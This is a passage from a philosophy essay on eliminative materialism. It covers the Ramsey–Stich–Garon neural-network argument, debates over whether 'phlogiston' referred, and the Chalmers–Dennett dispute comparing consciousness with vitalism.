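This was an argument against using belief as a scientific category. Botanists have no use for the category "weed", but weeds exist, and the argument likewise did not show that people have no beliefs. Showing that would require evidence that nothing in the head even resembles a belief, and Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon soon described what such evidence would look like.

### Networks in which no part stores a single belief

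Ramsey and colleagues began with an assumption of everyday psychology that they called propositional modularity. We take beliefs to be separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. We can suppose, for example, that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume that there is a fact about whether he based this conclusion on the hotel, the train or both.

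They then built a small neural network, a system of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". A learning procedure adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the training sentences.

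A network of this size stores what it has learned in 73 numbers, and nearly all of them help answer every question. No number or group of numbers stands for "Dogs have fur". If Clouseau's memory worked this way, Ramsey and colleagues argued, it would make no sense to ask whether his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train had produced the conclusion. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and its numbers differed throughout from those of the first. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share nothing, in the terms of the network theory, that we could identify as that belief.

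They concluded that if human memory works like this, propositional attitudes do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. They did not argue that it does work like this, and remarked that anyone who found the conclusion absurd could treat it as a reason to doubt the networks.

Some critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when a sentence comes in. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas a person has thousands of beliefs even when asleep. Others suggested that the belief is the network's standing tendency to produce the pattern, which is a better candidate because a tendency lasts. But the same connections produce all the tendencies, so we still could not say that one was active while another was inactive.

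Critics also doubted that such networks could ever learn more than a few thousand sentences. Large language models, trained with a descendant of the same procedure, have since learned far more. They have also made the other half of the argument less secure. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that separate beliefs might lie hidden in the numbers, and that finding them would seriously weaken their case. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. A network can therefore spread information over many numbers and still allow someone to change one fact at a time. Later researchers found that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts, so the separation is far from clean. Language models also do not settle how human memory works.

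Also, even if the networks show that our ordinary theory of belief is wrong, beliefs may still exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that there are no planets. Ramsey and colleagues raised this example themselves and conceded that no general rule separates cases like the planets from cases like phlogiston. They called each such decision a judgment call, and the difficulty later led Stich to give up eliminativism. William Lycan was willing to be wrong about almost everything we ordinarily say about belief, but he still expected the word to refer to some real inner state. Ramsey and colleagues replied that by such a generous standard phlogiston would exist too, and would be oxygen.

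Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thought that Ramsey and colleagues had expected too much of network theories. Quantum physicists do not mention tables and chairs, but this doesn't imply that there are none. A network theory might similarly fail to vindicate belief without showing that belief is unreal. Other critics, including Daniel Dennett, denied that everyday psychology requires beliefs to be separate inner parts. This objection is probably the most damaging, because few people who say that Henry forgot about the keys have any opinion about how his brain stored the information. The Clouseau example gives Ramsey and colleagues some support, since we do ask which of a person's reasons moved him, but we often accept that there may be no exact answer.

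### A claim about what exists, or a method?

In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, Ramsey treats eliminative materialism as a claim about what exists, so he does not apply the name to proposals that only break up a category, such as concepts or pain. Tümkaya answers that hardly any of the founders would qualify under this definition. Cornman was a critic, and Ramsey has doubted in print whether Rorty was an eliminative materialist.

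In Tümkaya's account, Sellars, Feyerabend and Rorty first showed that we could coherently imagine giving up our whole conception of the mind, and Stich and the Churchlands then explored what might replace it. None of them began with a list of things that do not exist, and any denial of existence would have to wait for scientific results. On this reading, those who would break up the category of concepts or of pain are continuing the founders' project. Tümkaya (2022) had already concluded, in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, that the Churchlands' version survives most criticisms.

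The texts partly support both readings. Churchland predicted that neuroscience will displace the things folk psychology posits, which is a claim about what exists, but he concluded from his evidence only that we should take this possibility seriously. The 1990 paper also fits Ramsey's definition, since he and his co-authors used "eliminativism" for the claim that some category of things does not exist, but they asserted that claim only conditionally. Stich's 1983 book, which is about how psychologists should classify mental states, fits Tümkaya's reading best.

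Phlogiston supports the two readings in different ways. Someone who denies that beliefs exist relies on the outcome of the chemical revolution, when chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Someone who recommends a method can learn from how chemists reached that conclusion, by adopting another theory that explained what phlogiston had been used to explain. Neuroscientists have not yet offered a theory that explains what "belief" is used to explain.

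## Whether the word "phlogiston" referred to anything, 1978 onwards

Even if neuroscientists explained behaviour without mentioning beliefs, eliminativists would still have to get from "the old theory was false" to "there are no beliefs". That step works for phlogiston but, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded, not for Ptolemy's planets. Many philosophers have explained the difference by reference, the relation between a word and the thing it names. On this account, "planet" named something all along, so Ptolemy was wrong about planets, whereas "phlogiston" never named anything.

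Realists in the philosophy of science argue that science would hardly be so successful if its terms did not name real things. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied that phlogiston theory had been fairly successful too, as had theories of the aether, the medium supposed to carry light. Yet the realist Hilary Putnam held that neither "phlogiston" nor "aether" referred to anything, though Dalton's "atom" and Mendel's "gene" did. Laudan added that a theory about real things can fail badly, as atomic theory did in the eighteenth century, when most chemists gave up on it because it was so little use to them.

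### Fitting a description

On the descriptive view, which includes Lewis's account of roles, a scientific term works like a long description and refers to whatever fits most of it. Stahl might have described phlogiston as an ingredient of every metal and of everything that burns. It leaves a metal that turns to calx, and passes from charcoal into a calx to make metal again. Oxygen fits none of this, since it enters the metal during calcination and leaves the calx during smelting. If nothing else fits well enough either, "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

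Whether "phlogiston" referred to anything depends on whose description of it we use. By 1785 French chemists held several incompatible ones, as Lavoisier complained in the essay that *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I* (2015) presents in English. It also depends on how accurate the description must be. Scientists eventually correct nearly every theory, so if a description had to be wholly true, hardly any old term would refer, and we could expect the same of our own terms.

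### Naming a cause

Saul Kripke and Putnam developed the causal view in the 1970s partly to avoid that result. On this view, a word names whatever people first applied it to, and later speakers inherit the connection from earlier ones. If someone holds up a lump of metal and calls it "gold", the word then names that kind of metal, even if everyone who uses it is mistaken about the metal's properties. Kripke thought gold might even turn out not to be yellow.

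Nobody could produce a sample of phlogiston, and Stahl said that he had named it after its effect. If he meant "whatever causes burning", the causal view seems to make oxygen what he named, and "Phlogiston exists" would then be true. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, forthcoming in *Synthese*, reviews the attempts to avoid this conclusion and adapts an example from the philosopher Berent Enç. A gardener finds his lettuces destroyed and says that he will call whatever did it Snowwhite. The next morning his teacup is broken. Unless he has inferred something about the culprit, perhaps from teeth marks or footprints, he has no grounds for saying whether Snowwhite broke it.

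Several philosophers therefore combine the two views. Stathis Psillos proposed that a term refers to a thing only if the thing causes the phenomena and does so in the way the term's users described:

"phlogiston" refers to x if and only if x causes burning, and x does so by leaving the burning body

Oxygen meets the first condition and fails the second. But early physicists were also wrong about electrons, since they thought an electron has a definite position and momentum at every moment. Hao answers that their description was true of the conditions in which they worked. In a cloud chamber, a passing particle leaves a trail of droplets far too coarse to show quantum effects, and electrons do behave as if they followed definite paths. So the word "electron" referred to something. The same defence fails for phlogiston, because there is no apparatus in which a single ingredient escapes from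 every burning body.

This theory gives the answer most people want, that phlogiston does not exist, but only because its supporters adjusted it to do so. They rejected the simple causal view because it implied that phlogiston exists, so they must have had some other reason for thinking that it does not.

### Two sentences by Priestley

"Dephlogisticated air" is a harder case than "phlogiston". The phrase means air with the phlogiston removed, so if there is no phlogiston, there is no such air. Yet Priestley had jars of the gas he called by this name. In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, Kitcher (1978) proposed that the phrase sometimes named oxygen and sometimes named nothing, so we have to look at each use.

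In one passage Priestley reports that mice had lived well in dephlogisticated air, so he was curious to breathe it himself. It felt much like common air, but he fancied that his breast "felt peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards". He and the mice had breathed oxygen. Kitcher thinks Priestley was talking about oxygen in this passage and that what he said was true.

In the other passage Priestley is working out what the new gas is. He tested the quality of air by mixing it with nitrous air (nitric oxide). Red fumes form and dissolve in water, so the mixture shrinks, and it shrinks more if the air is good for breathing. Priestley thought that the air was absorbing phlogiston from the nitrous air. The new gas was "capable of taking more phlogiston from nitrous air" than common air was, so he inferred that it had contained less to begin with and must be highly dephlogisticated. This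 argument makes no sense if we translate his conclusion as "this gas is oxygen", because it requires "dephlogisticated air" to mean air with little or no phlogiston in it, and in that sense the phrase named nothing.

Kitcher relied on the philosopher Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, which is that, when interpreting people, we should suppose their beliefs relate to one another and to the world much as ours do. Kitcher traced each use of a phrase to the event that best explains it, such as Stahl's definition of phlogiston or an encounter with a gas in a jar. He called the set of all such events the phrase's reference potential.

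He illustrated the idea with a millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impostor to live her public life for her in a new town. A neighbour who promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen means the millionairess, and cannot keep his promise. When the neighbour says that Eustacia has invited him skiing, he means the impostor, so he uses one name for two people without knowing it.

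Kitcher argued against Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who had claimed that no one can express an old theory in the language of the one that replaced it. He agreed that no single modern term translates "dephlogisticated air". But Priestley had said that the gas from calx of mercury was air without phlogiston, so Lavoisier could work out whether Priestley meant the gas or air without phlogiston. This fits how chemists behaved, since Blagden could replace "dephlogisticated" with "oxygenated" in his note about the dog without changing his mind about what the dog had breathed.

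Priestley could hardly have avoided the ambiguity by being more careful. If he had given the gas a new name and then heated more calx of mercury, he would have had to assume that this method always produces the same gas to use the name for the second batch. Any name a scientist uses twice depends on some assumption of this kind, which might be false.

Kitcher thought "phlogiston" sometimes referred to something. After Priestley decided in the early 1780s that inflammable air was phlogiston, he used the word in letters to record the properties of that gas, which we call hydrogen.

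### Whether the uses can be sorted

In 2005 the philosopher Christina McLeish objected that Kitcher had no way of telling the two kinds of use apart. If we sorted them by what makes best sense to us, what Priestley was referring to in the 1770s would depend on our knowledge that the jar contained oxygen, which he did not have. That goes against the principle of humanity, which requires us to make sense of him through his own beliefs.

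We might instead sort them by physical facts, such as which gas went into his lungs. But when he breathed oxygen, he was also breathing a gas, something breathable and, because his samples were impure, a mixture. His contact with the sample does not determine which of these he was naming. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as".

One way to decide what Priestley was referring to is to ask what he would have said if someone had convinced him that phlogiston did not exist. He might have withdrawn his remark about the mice, or he might have kept it and renamed the gas. McLeish doubted that there is a fact about which he would have done. Even if there is, she saw no reason why his answer should settle what he was actually referring to. The historical record does not help, because Priestley died in 1804 still believing in phlogiston.

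McLeish has a good case against any rule that would sort every use of a term as referring or not referring. Priestley thought the gas in his jar was air without phlogiston, so he had no reason to mean one rather than the other. In 2006 she proposed that in such borderline cases a term partly refers and partly fails to refer.

Hao defends a weaker version of Kitcher's distinction with an example Keith Donnellan gave in 1966. A guest at a party sees a man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" If the glass contains water, the guest has still asked about that man. Now suppose the chairman of a teetotallers' union is told that somebody is drinking a martini at the annual party. He might ask the same question, but if nobody is drinking one, he has asked about no one. Hao thinks that Priestley was like the chairman before he had isolated the gas and like the guest when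 he described his experiments, and that some of his other remarks are ambiguous.

Historians can accept this, because to learn from Priestley that mice survive well in the gas from heated calx of mercury, we need to know only which jar he used.

### A pattern that survived

James Ladyman thinks the dispute about reference is beside the point. In *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011), he defends the view that successful theories tend to be right about structure, meaning the lawlike relations between things, even when they are wrong about the things themselves. The usual example is Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, which he derived believing that light was a vibration of the aether. Physicists kept the equations after they gave up the aether.

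Phlogiston theory had a structure too. Chemists who believed in it treated burning and calcination as one kind of change, dephlogistication, and smelting as its reverse. Whenever one body lost phlogiston, another had to take it up. Ladyman's claim is that this pattern is real and survives as oxidation and reduction. ("Reduction" is here a chemist's word for the opposite of oxidation, and has nothing to do with the philosophers' reduction of one thing to another.) Chemists now define oxidation as the loss of electrons and reduction as their gain, and one never happens without the other. When lead turns to calx, each lead atom loses electrons and an oxygen atom gains them:

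Pb → Pb²⁺ + 2e⁻

O + 2e⁻ → O²⁻

Scheele's work on chlorine is good evidence for Ladyman's view. In 1774 Scheele treated a black mineral, now called manganese dioxide, with marine acid (hydrochloric acid) and obtained a yellow-green gas, which he called dephlogisticated marine acid. The gas is the acid without its hydrogen, not the acid with extra oxygen, as Lavoisier's followers insisted. In this reaction the acid's chlorine gives up electrons to the manganese, so by modern standards Scheele had classified the change correctly. Chang notes that Scheele also saw the mineral dissolve only partly in acid, but completely when he added something rich in phlogiston, such as sugar. A chemist would now say that the sugar supplies electrons, which turn the manganese into a soluble form.

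All of Cavendish's equations also balance if we read his φ as a pair of electrons. The "water" he found in inflammable air is then two hydrogen atoms without their electrons, and the "water" in dephlogisticated air is an oxygen atom with two extra electrons. He was wrong to call either of them water.

Ladyman grants that some of the theory's central terms can be regarded as referring, but he concludes that realists should not rest their case on whether they do. An eliminativist can accept nearly all of this. We can say that dephlogistication was a real process and that there is no phlogiston, just as we can say that there are sunsets although the sun does not go down. But this does weaken phlogiston as a warning about concepts like belief. If we use "belief" mainly to sort people's behaviour into useful patterns, those patterns might survive even if psychologists found nothing in the head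 that deserved to be called a belief.

### Phlogiston renamed

Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, claims that "phlogiston" referred throughout the chemical revolution to a natural substance, the matter of fire, and that Lavoisier eliminated the word but kept the substance under the name caloric. Lavoisier's own writing gives this some support. In a draft of April 1773 he used "phlogiston" for the fire he thought was bound up in gases and vapours. In the 1785 essay, as the *Translator's preface* to the English version points out, he introduced his fluid of heat with the words "whatever it is", so he was naming an unknown thing by its role, as Stahl had done.

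Phlogiston and caloric had different roles, since Stahl put phlogiston in the burning body and Lavoisier put caloric in the oxygen gas. Lewowicz's claim that the two words named the same thing fits Macquer better, because he thought phlogiston was fire in a fixed form. A more basic difficulty is that caloric does not exist. Even if the claim were right, Lavoisier would only have repeated a mistake under a new name, and neither word would have referred to a natural substance.

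Lewowicz (2011), in *The term phlogiston and the notion of "failure to refer"*, argues instead that to refer to something, a speaker must be able to have thoughts about it, and can gain that ability through education or conversation. Phlogiston might be a fictional entity, and we can refer to fictional entities. This explains how Kirwan and Lavoisier could argue about phlogiston and understand each other, much as two readers can argue about Sherlock Holmes. But it doesn't support the existence of phlogiston as a substance. An eliminativist could agree that "belief" refers in the way that "Sherlock Holmes" does.

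### What chemists lost

Thomas Kuhn pointed out in 1962 that the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, while Lavoisier's theory could not. Supporters of phlogiston believed that all metals contained it and their ores did not. Lavoisier regarded the metals as simple substances, so he had no shared ingredient to point to. Physicists found a good explanation only around 1900, when they began to attribute the shine and conductivity of metals to electrons that move freely through them.

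In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), Chang argued that chemists had dropped phlogiston too soon. He compared it with two things that chemists later needed, chemical energy and electrons. Chemists who called charcoal rich in phlogiston were recording that it could give out a great deal of heat, and Lavoisier's successors, who concentrated on weight and composition, had no good term for this. The chemist William Odling had already compared phlogiston with chemical energy in 1871. Electrons pass from one body to another much as phlogiston was supposed to. Chang thinks that chemists might have arrived at both ideas sooner if they had kept phlogiston.

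The table compares the main things that Stahl's followers said about phlogiston with the things that people have since proposed as its referent.

| Phlogiston was supposed to | Oxygen | Electrons | Chemical energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| be in a metal but not in its calx | No, the reverse | No, both contain them | Roughly, since metal and oxygen together have more energy than the calx |
| leave a body that burns | No, it combines with the body | Partly, since they shift towards the oxygen | Yes, as heat and light |
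| pass from charcoal to a calx in smelting | No, the reverse | Yes | Partly, since the fire supplies energy that the metal keeps |

The comparisons with electrons and with energy are both closer than the comparison with oxygen, but neither is exact. When lead turns to calx, its electrons stay in the calx with the oxygen that takes them, rather than going into the air. The energy released by burning does not come simply from the fuel. In 2015 the chemist Klaus Schmidt-Rohr calculated that burning almost any organic fuel releases about 418 kilojoules for each mole (32 grams) of oxygen used, because the bond in an oxygen molecule is unusually weak. Lavoisier, who thought the heat came from the oxygen gas, was nearer the truth on this point than Stahl.

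Chang has better evidence for what chemists lost by abandoning phlogiston than for what they might have gained by keeping it. They lost an explanation of why metals are alike, and for a time they misclassified chlorine. Ritter and Davy were both working with electric batteries soon after 1800 and were open to something like phlogiston, but this did not lead either of them to the electron. Mayer and Helmholtz reached the conservation of energy in the 1840s by thinking about blood, muscles and perpetual motion.

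In a 2011 paper, Chang also proposed that a stable set of laboratory operations keeps a term's reference steady. Phlogiston does quite well by this standard, as Kim's account would suggest. Hao replies that repeatable operations are not enough. Early physicists could build a cloud chamber, and the electrons in it had the properties that the physicists ascribed to electrons. Stahl could repeatedly turn ash back into tin, but nothing in his crucible had the properties he ascribed to phlogiston.

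### Stich changes his mind

These disputes bear on belief, and they led Stich to abandon his best-known conclusion. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he wrote that he and other eliminativists had assumed that if everyday psychology is badly mistaken, there are no beliefs. Lycan had shown him that this needs an argument. Stich first looked for one in the correct theory of reference, but came to think that such a theory would not help. If it only describes our intuitions about which words name what, it is unclear why those intuitions should decide what exists. If it describes a relation that is useful to some science, there may be several such relations, and they may give different answers. He came to suspect that whether scientists say "there are no such things" or "we were wrong about them" sometimes depends on personalities and social circumstances rather than on any principle.

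Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, turned this into a general objection. They set out the eliminativist's argument in steps:

1. Everyday psychology is a theory, and "belief" is one of its central terms.
2. The theory is false and radically misleading.
3. The central terms of a radically misleading theory refer to nothing.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it.
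6. So there are no beliefs.

Lycan was willing to accept the first two steps. But he preferred the causal view to the descriptive view behind step 3, so he still expected "belief" to refer to something. From this and step 5, he could conclude that there are beliefs.

Step 5 looks obvious, and Bishop and Stich agree that any relation worth calling reference must satisfy it. But they object that nobody has shown that the relation in step 3, or the one Lycan preferred, satisfies it. The two relations connect the same word to different things, so at most one of them can. Until someone shows which one does, neither side may use step 5 to infer what exists from a claim about a word.

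We can put "phlogiston" in place of "belief". On the descriptive view the word names nothing, so there is no phlogiston. On the simple causal view it names oxygen, so phlogiston exists. People who disagree about which conclusion is right can still agree about every experiment ever done on burning.

Bishop and Stich raise the same objection to Kitcher, who wanted to show that Priestley had said many true things about oxygen. Kitcher defended his approach by comparing it to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there was an unseen planet, and then inferred where it would appear. Kitcher thought a historian could similarly infer what Priestley's words referred to, and then which of his statements were true. Bishop and Stich reply that the astronomers had Newton's physics to support each step. The Berlin astronomer Johann Galle found the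 planet on 23 September 1846, the same day he received Urbain Leverrier's letter predicting its position, and no theory of reference has a comparable record of success.

Some philosophers think there is nothing more to reference than truisms such as step 5. On this view, "phlogiston" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is phlogiston. These philosophers need no further argument to connect reference with existence, but they cannot use reference to settle what exists. They must find out whether there is any phlogiston before they can tell whether the word refers.

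### Arguing about the thing itself

Bishop and Stich are right about the argument they attack. Philosophers have used the non-existence of phlogiston as a test that theories of reference must pass, so we cannot learn from those theories that phlogiston does not exist. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* adds the worry that rival chemical theories may each require a different theory of reference before we can understand their claims about the world. If so, a theory of reference would be a poor way to decide between them.

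But chemists had an argument for giving up phlogiston that used no theory of reference. Nearly everyone who used the word, from Stahl to Kirwan, agreed that phlogiston was an ingredient of metals that was missing from their calxes, though Cavendish made an exception of mercury. Chemists found that metals have no such ingredient and that a calx is the metal with something added, so phlogiston does not exist. Bishop and Stich's objection does not apply to this argument, because its premises are about metals rather than words.

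The argument depends on its first premise, which somebody could reject. Someone impressed by Scheele and Cavendish might say that being an ingredient was never essential to phlogiston, that phlogiston was whatever passes between bodies in burning and smelting, and that it turned out to be electrons. I cannot see what experiment would show this person to be wrong. We would agree about where every electron goes and disagree only about whether electrons are similar enough to what Stahl had in mind to be called phlogiston. Campbell Brown and David Papineau have since suggested that the dispute over whether consciousness exists is indeterminate in a similar way.

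An eliminativist about belief can therefore argue as the chemists did, provided that there is some feature that anything must have to count as a belief. Demons have such a feature, because nothing could be a demon without being a spirit of some kind. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that beliefs would have to be separate inner states, but Dennett denied this. Until eliminativists establish some such requirement, a discovery about the brain could show that we have been wrong about beliefs without showing that we have none.

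## Vitalism and the hard problem of consciousness, from 1991

Philosophers could compare belief with phlogiston because people use beliefs to explain behaviour. The comparison works less well for pain or the taste of coffee, which people seem to feel rather than infer. Philosophers who expect science to account for felt experience have more often compared it with life. Biologists explained growth, reproduction and metabolism, and hardly anyone now asks what else makes a bacterium alive besides these. Neuroscientists might one day explain consciousness just as fully.

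In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems are to explain how the brain does things such as telling stimuli apart, combining information, reporting its own states, directing attention and waking up. Chalmers thought these might take a century or two to solve, but that scientists know they are looking for a mechanism that does each job. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any of this. We could follow every step by which the visual system sorts light of different wavelengths and still ask why we see a vivid red, and why the sorting does not go on "in the dark", without any experience.

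### A vitalist who grants everything

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Daniel Dennett replied to Chalmers with an imaginary vitalist, building on a passage in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. The vitalist tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism, self-repair and immune defence are the easy problems of life, though they may take another century to solve. He says the really hard problem is life itself, because he can imagine something that does all these things and isn't alive. Dennett answers that the vitalist cannot really imagine this. Something that feeds, grows, heals and reproduces is alive, and no further question remains. Chalmers had agreed that such a question about life would be a conceptual mistake, so Dennett asked him to show that his question about consciousness was not one too.

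Dennett's other example is a made-up neuroscientist called Crock, who admits at the end of his book that he has said almost nothing about perception, the comprehension of what the eye takes in. Brain scientists once made the same mistake by treating vision like television, with a picture travelling from the eye to a screen in the brain, where understanding would begin. But the analysis starts in the retina, and anyone who saves it for the end will misdescribe every earlier stage. Dennett thinks scientists should likewise break the redness of red into its functions from the start and distribute them throughout their model of the brain.

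On this analogy, people would still be conscious, just as bacteria are still alive, and would lose only the conviction that something about consciousness remains unexplained.

Chalmers had proposed adding experience to the basic features of the world, alongside mass, charge and space-time. Dennett compared this to "cutism", the proposal that cuteness is a fundamental property of physics because some things just are cute. He thought cutism was weaker than vitalism, because vitalists at least hoped a vital force would explain phenomena, such as metabolism and self-repair, that they could describe without mentioning it.

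### What vitalists wanted explained

Chalmers had foreseen the comparison with vitalism in 1995. Two years later Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, replied to 26 commentaries, including Dennett's. His argument comes to this:

1. A physical theory explains how things are structured and what they do.
2. To explain life, it is enough to explain how living things are structured and what they do.
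3. To explain experience, this is not enough.
4. So a physical theory could explain life completely and leave experience unexplained.

In his view the vitalists themselves accepted the second step. They asked how a merely physical system could reproduce or adapt to its surroundings, but never why reproduction was accompanied by life. They doubted that chemistry could produce these abilities, and their doubts went away when biochemists showed how it does. Chalmers says it is no accident that Dennett's vitalist is imaginary.

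He also argued, as Cornman had about sensations, that nobody posits experience to explain something else. Biologists could discard vital force once they had another explanation of what living things do, but experience is itself what needs explaining, so a theory that leaves it out is inadequate.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects experience to disappear as vital force did. But Dennett's vitalist was asking about life, which also needed explaining and which biologists kept. Against that comparison, the argument depends entirely on the third step.

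Dennett denies that consciousness includes anything beyond functions and dispositions to perform them, and he cites his own mind as evidence. The things that impress him about his consciousness include his delight in some things and dismay at others, his inability to keep more than a few items in mind, and his capacity to be moved to tears by the memory of a death. He considers all of these to be functions or such dispositions. Without them, he says, nothing is left except some people's odd conviction that something more remains.

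Chalmers found it far from obvious that delight and foreboding are only functions, and thought the list left out the most striking items, such as the visual field and the feel of an emotion. He also borrowed an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. A colour has hue, saturation and brightness. Without hue, there may be nothing worth calling a colour, but it does not follow that colour is only hue. Similarly, even if experience could not exist without its functions, it might be more than those functions.

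That defeats the subtraction argument, but not Dennett's position. Chalmers granted that it would be partly fair to complain that he had no argument for his own starting point either, since he assumed that people are conscious in a sense that goes beyond what they can do and report. He defended the assumption on the grounds that most people share it, citing informal surveys in which a large majority, even at Dennett's own university, thought that something more than functions needed explaining. Dennett accepted that his view was counterintuitive. This gives him the heavier burden of argument, but it does not show that he is wrong, since most people once thought they could see the sky turning around the Earth.

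### Heat, light and identity

Other critics compared the hard problem to imaginary hard problems of heat and light. Chalmers answered that if an explanation of heat leaves anything out, it is what heat feels like. Physicists explained why heat expands metals and starts fires, but set aside the sensation of heat. Similarly, their theory of light describes how electromagnetic radiation behaves, but not what it is like to see. These reductions succeeded partly by postponing questions about experience, which a theory of consciousness cannot do.

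Some materialists accept that experience is real and conceptually distinct from any function, but still think it is a brain process. Valerie Hardcastle and Tom Clark, for example, argued that if a kind of experience and a kind of brain activity always occur together, the best explanation is that they are the same thing. Consciousness would then be like light, which physicists kept as a concept and identified with electromagnetic waves.

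Chalmers objected that other identities can be derived from the physical facts. Someone who has all those facts and knows what "gene" means can work out that genes are made of DNA, because DNA does what genes were supposed to do. Nobody can work out from the same facts that a pattern of firing neurons is a pain, so that identity would be an extra assumption, much like a new law of nature. David Papineau thinks identities don't have explanations. There is plenty of evidence that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain, for instance, but no reason why he was. Papineau seems right that an identity needs no cause, but Chalmers was asking how we could derive it, and even the fact about Twain would follow from a full enough description of one man's life.

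### Arguing from ignorance

Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, doubted that anybody knew enough to say which problems were hard. She accused believers in a hard problem of arguing from ignorance, by concluding that science can never explain consciousness because it understands very little about it now. Adding "I cannot imagine how it could" doesn't help, because that is only a fact about the speaker. Her biology teacher at school had been a vitalist who could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules of protein, fat and sugar, and thought this showed that chemistry would never explain life.

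Patricia Churchland gave examples of how badly people judge in advance which problems will be hard. Astronomers thought more data would resolve a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but explaining it took Einstein's general relativity. The composition of the stars seemed impossible to learn because nobody could collect a sample, until chemists found that each element leaves a recognisable pattern in the light it gives off. Before 1953 many biologists expected to learn how proteins fold long before they learned how parents pass on traits, but they worked out heredity first. Programs that could predict the folded shape of most proteins arrived only around 2020.

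She also objected that the division into easy and hard problems settles an open question by definition. Some scientists suspect that attention and short-term memory are essential parts of consciousness, and experiments should decide whether they are right.

Her diagnosis fits the biology teacher, but Chalmers replied that it does not fit his own argument, because "we don't know" is not one of his premises. He claims that explaining experience is a different task from explaining what a system does, however much we learn about what it does.

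The charge still has some force against his third step. People usually accept that step because they can imagine a being that behaves exactly as we do and feels nothing, which philosophers call a zombie. Churchland answered that imagining a thing does not make it possible. She cited Francis Crick, who said that one might as well imagine a gas that isn't hot even though its molecules move fast. That example is weaker than it looks, because once we know that fast molecules expand metals and start fires, the only thing we can still imagine missing from the gas is the way it feels to the touch. She makes a better point when she warns more generally that we can seem to imagine many things that turn out to be impossible, and that people are worst at telling what is possible in subjects they know little about.

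She repeated the charge in her book *Touching a Nerve* (2013), this time against Colin McGinn, who thinks that the human mind may be unable to understand consciousness. McGinn reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books and objected that we clearly can infer some kinds of knowledge from ignorance. He has a point, since people who have never learned Greek can be sure that they will not read Homer in the original this evening. But they know what reading Homer requires, and it is disputed whether anyone knows what explaining consciousness requires.

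### What the old vitalists wrote

Chalmers claimed that no vitalist ever asked about life beyond its functions. Garrett (2006) disputed this historical claim in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, arguing that Dennett's analogy has merit and that we should be sceptical of Chalmers's argument.

His strongest example is Nehemiah Grew, an English botanist and physician whose philosophy of life he had studied in an earlier paper. In 1701 Grew argued that no mixture or arrangement of matter, however fine, could produce life. The parts of a watch, he said, are no more alive once assembled than when they lie in a heap. An ear cannot hear merely because it is well made, and adding nerves to the ear and a brain to the nerves only adds one body to another.

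Grew thought that no amount of mechanism, however sophisticated, could ever add up to life. According to Chalmers, vitalists never used this kind of argument, so to that extent Garrett is right. But Grew's example was an ear, and he thought mechanism alone could not give it hearing. He was asking, at least in part, how matter could sense anything. That makes him a poor example of somebody whose hard problem about life was solved by advances in biology, because the part of his argument that concerns hearing looks much as it did in 1701.

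On the whole, the historical record supports Chalmers. Most of the vitalists whose questions biologists answered were asking about functions, as Liebig was about digestion and Driesch about development. Neither of them granted that chemistry had explained these things and then asked for a further explanation. Even Patricia Churchland's teacher, who was puzzled by life in general, was asking how it could come about.

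Joseph LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, reached the same conclusion by separating seven claims that had been called vitalism. He was arguing against John Searle, who believes that consciousness is real and biological and expected that understanding brain mechanisms better would remove its mystery, as biochemistry had removed the mystery of life.

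| Vitalist claim | Did the discovery of mechanisms settle it, according to LaPorte? |
|---|---|
| Only living tissue can make organic chemicals | Experiments refuted it, whether or not anyone understood the mechanisms |
| Only a vital factor can regulate an embryo's development | It could be settled in this way |
| Forces found nowhere else maintain living tissue | Yes |
| Sensation and consciousness belong to an immaterial life spirit | No |
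| Free action belongs to an immaterial life spirit | No |
| Biology cannot be reduced to chemistry and physics | No, and it depends on what "reduced" means |
| Life is an emergent property | No |

The first three claims were about which substances and forces are at work in a living body, and experiments could settle that. Nobody doubted that a chemical mechanism, if there was one, could digest food, but people do doubt that any mechanism could explain why there is feeling. The fourth claim is about consciousness itself, and vitalists were still using it as one of their main arguments in 1939. LaPorte points out that Searle cannot cite the defeat of vitalism as a precedent for solving the problem of consciousness, because the vitalists raised that problem and nobody has solved it.

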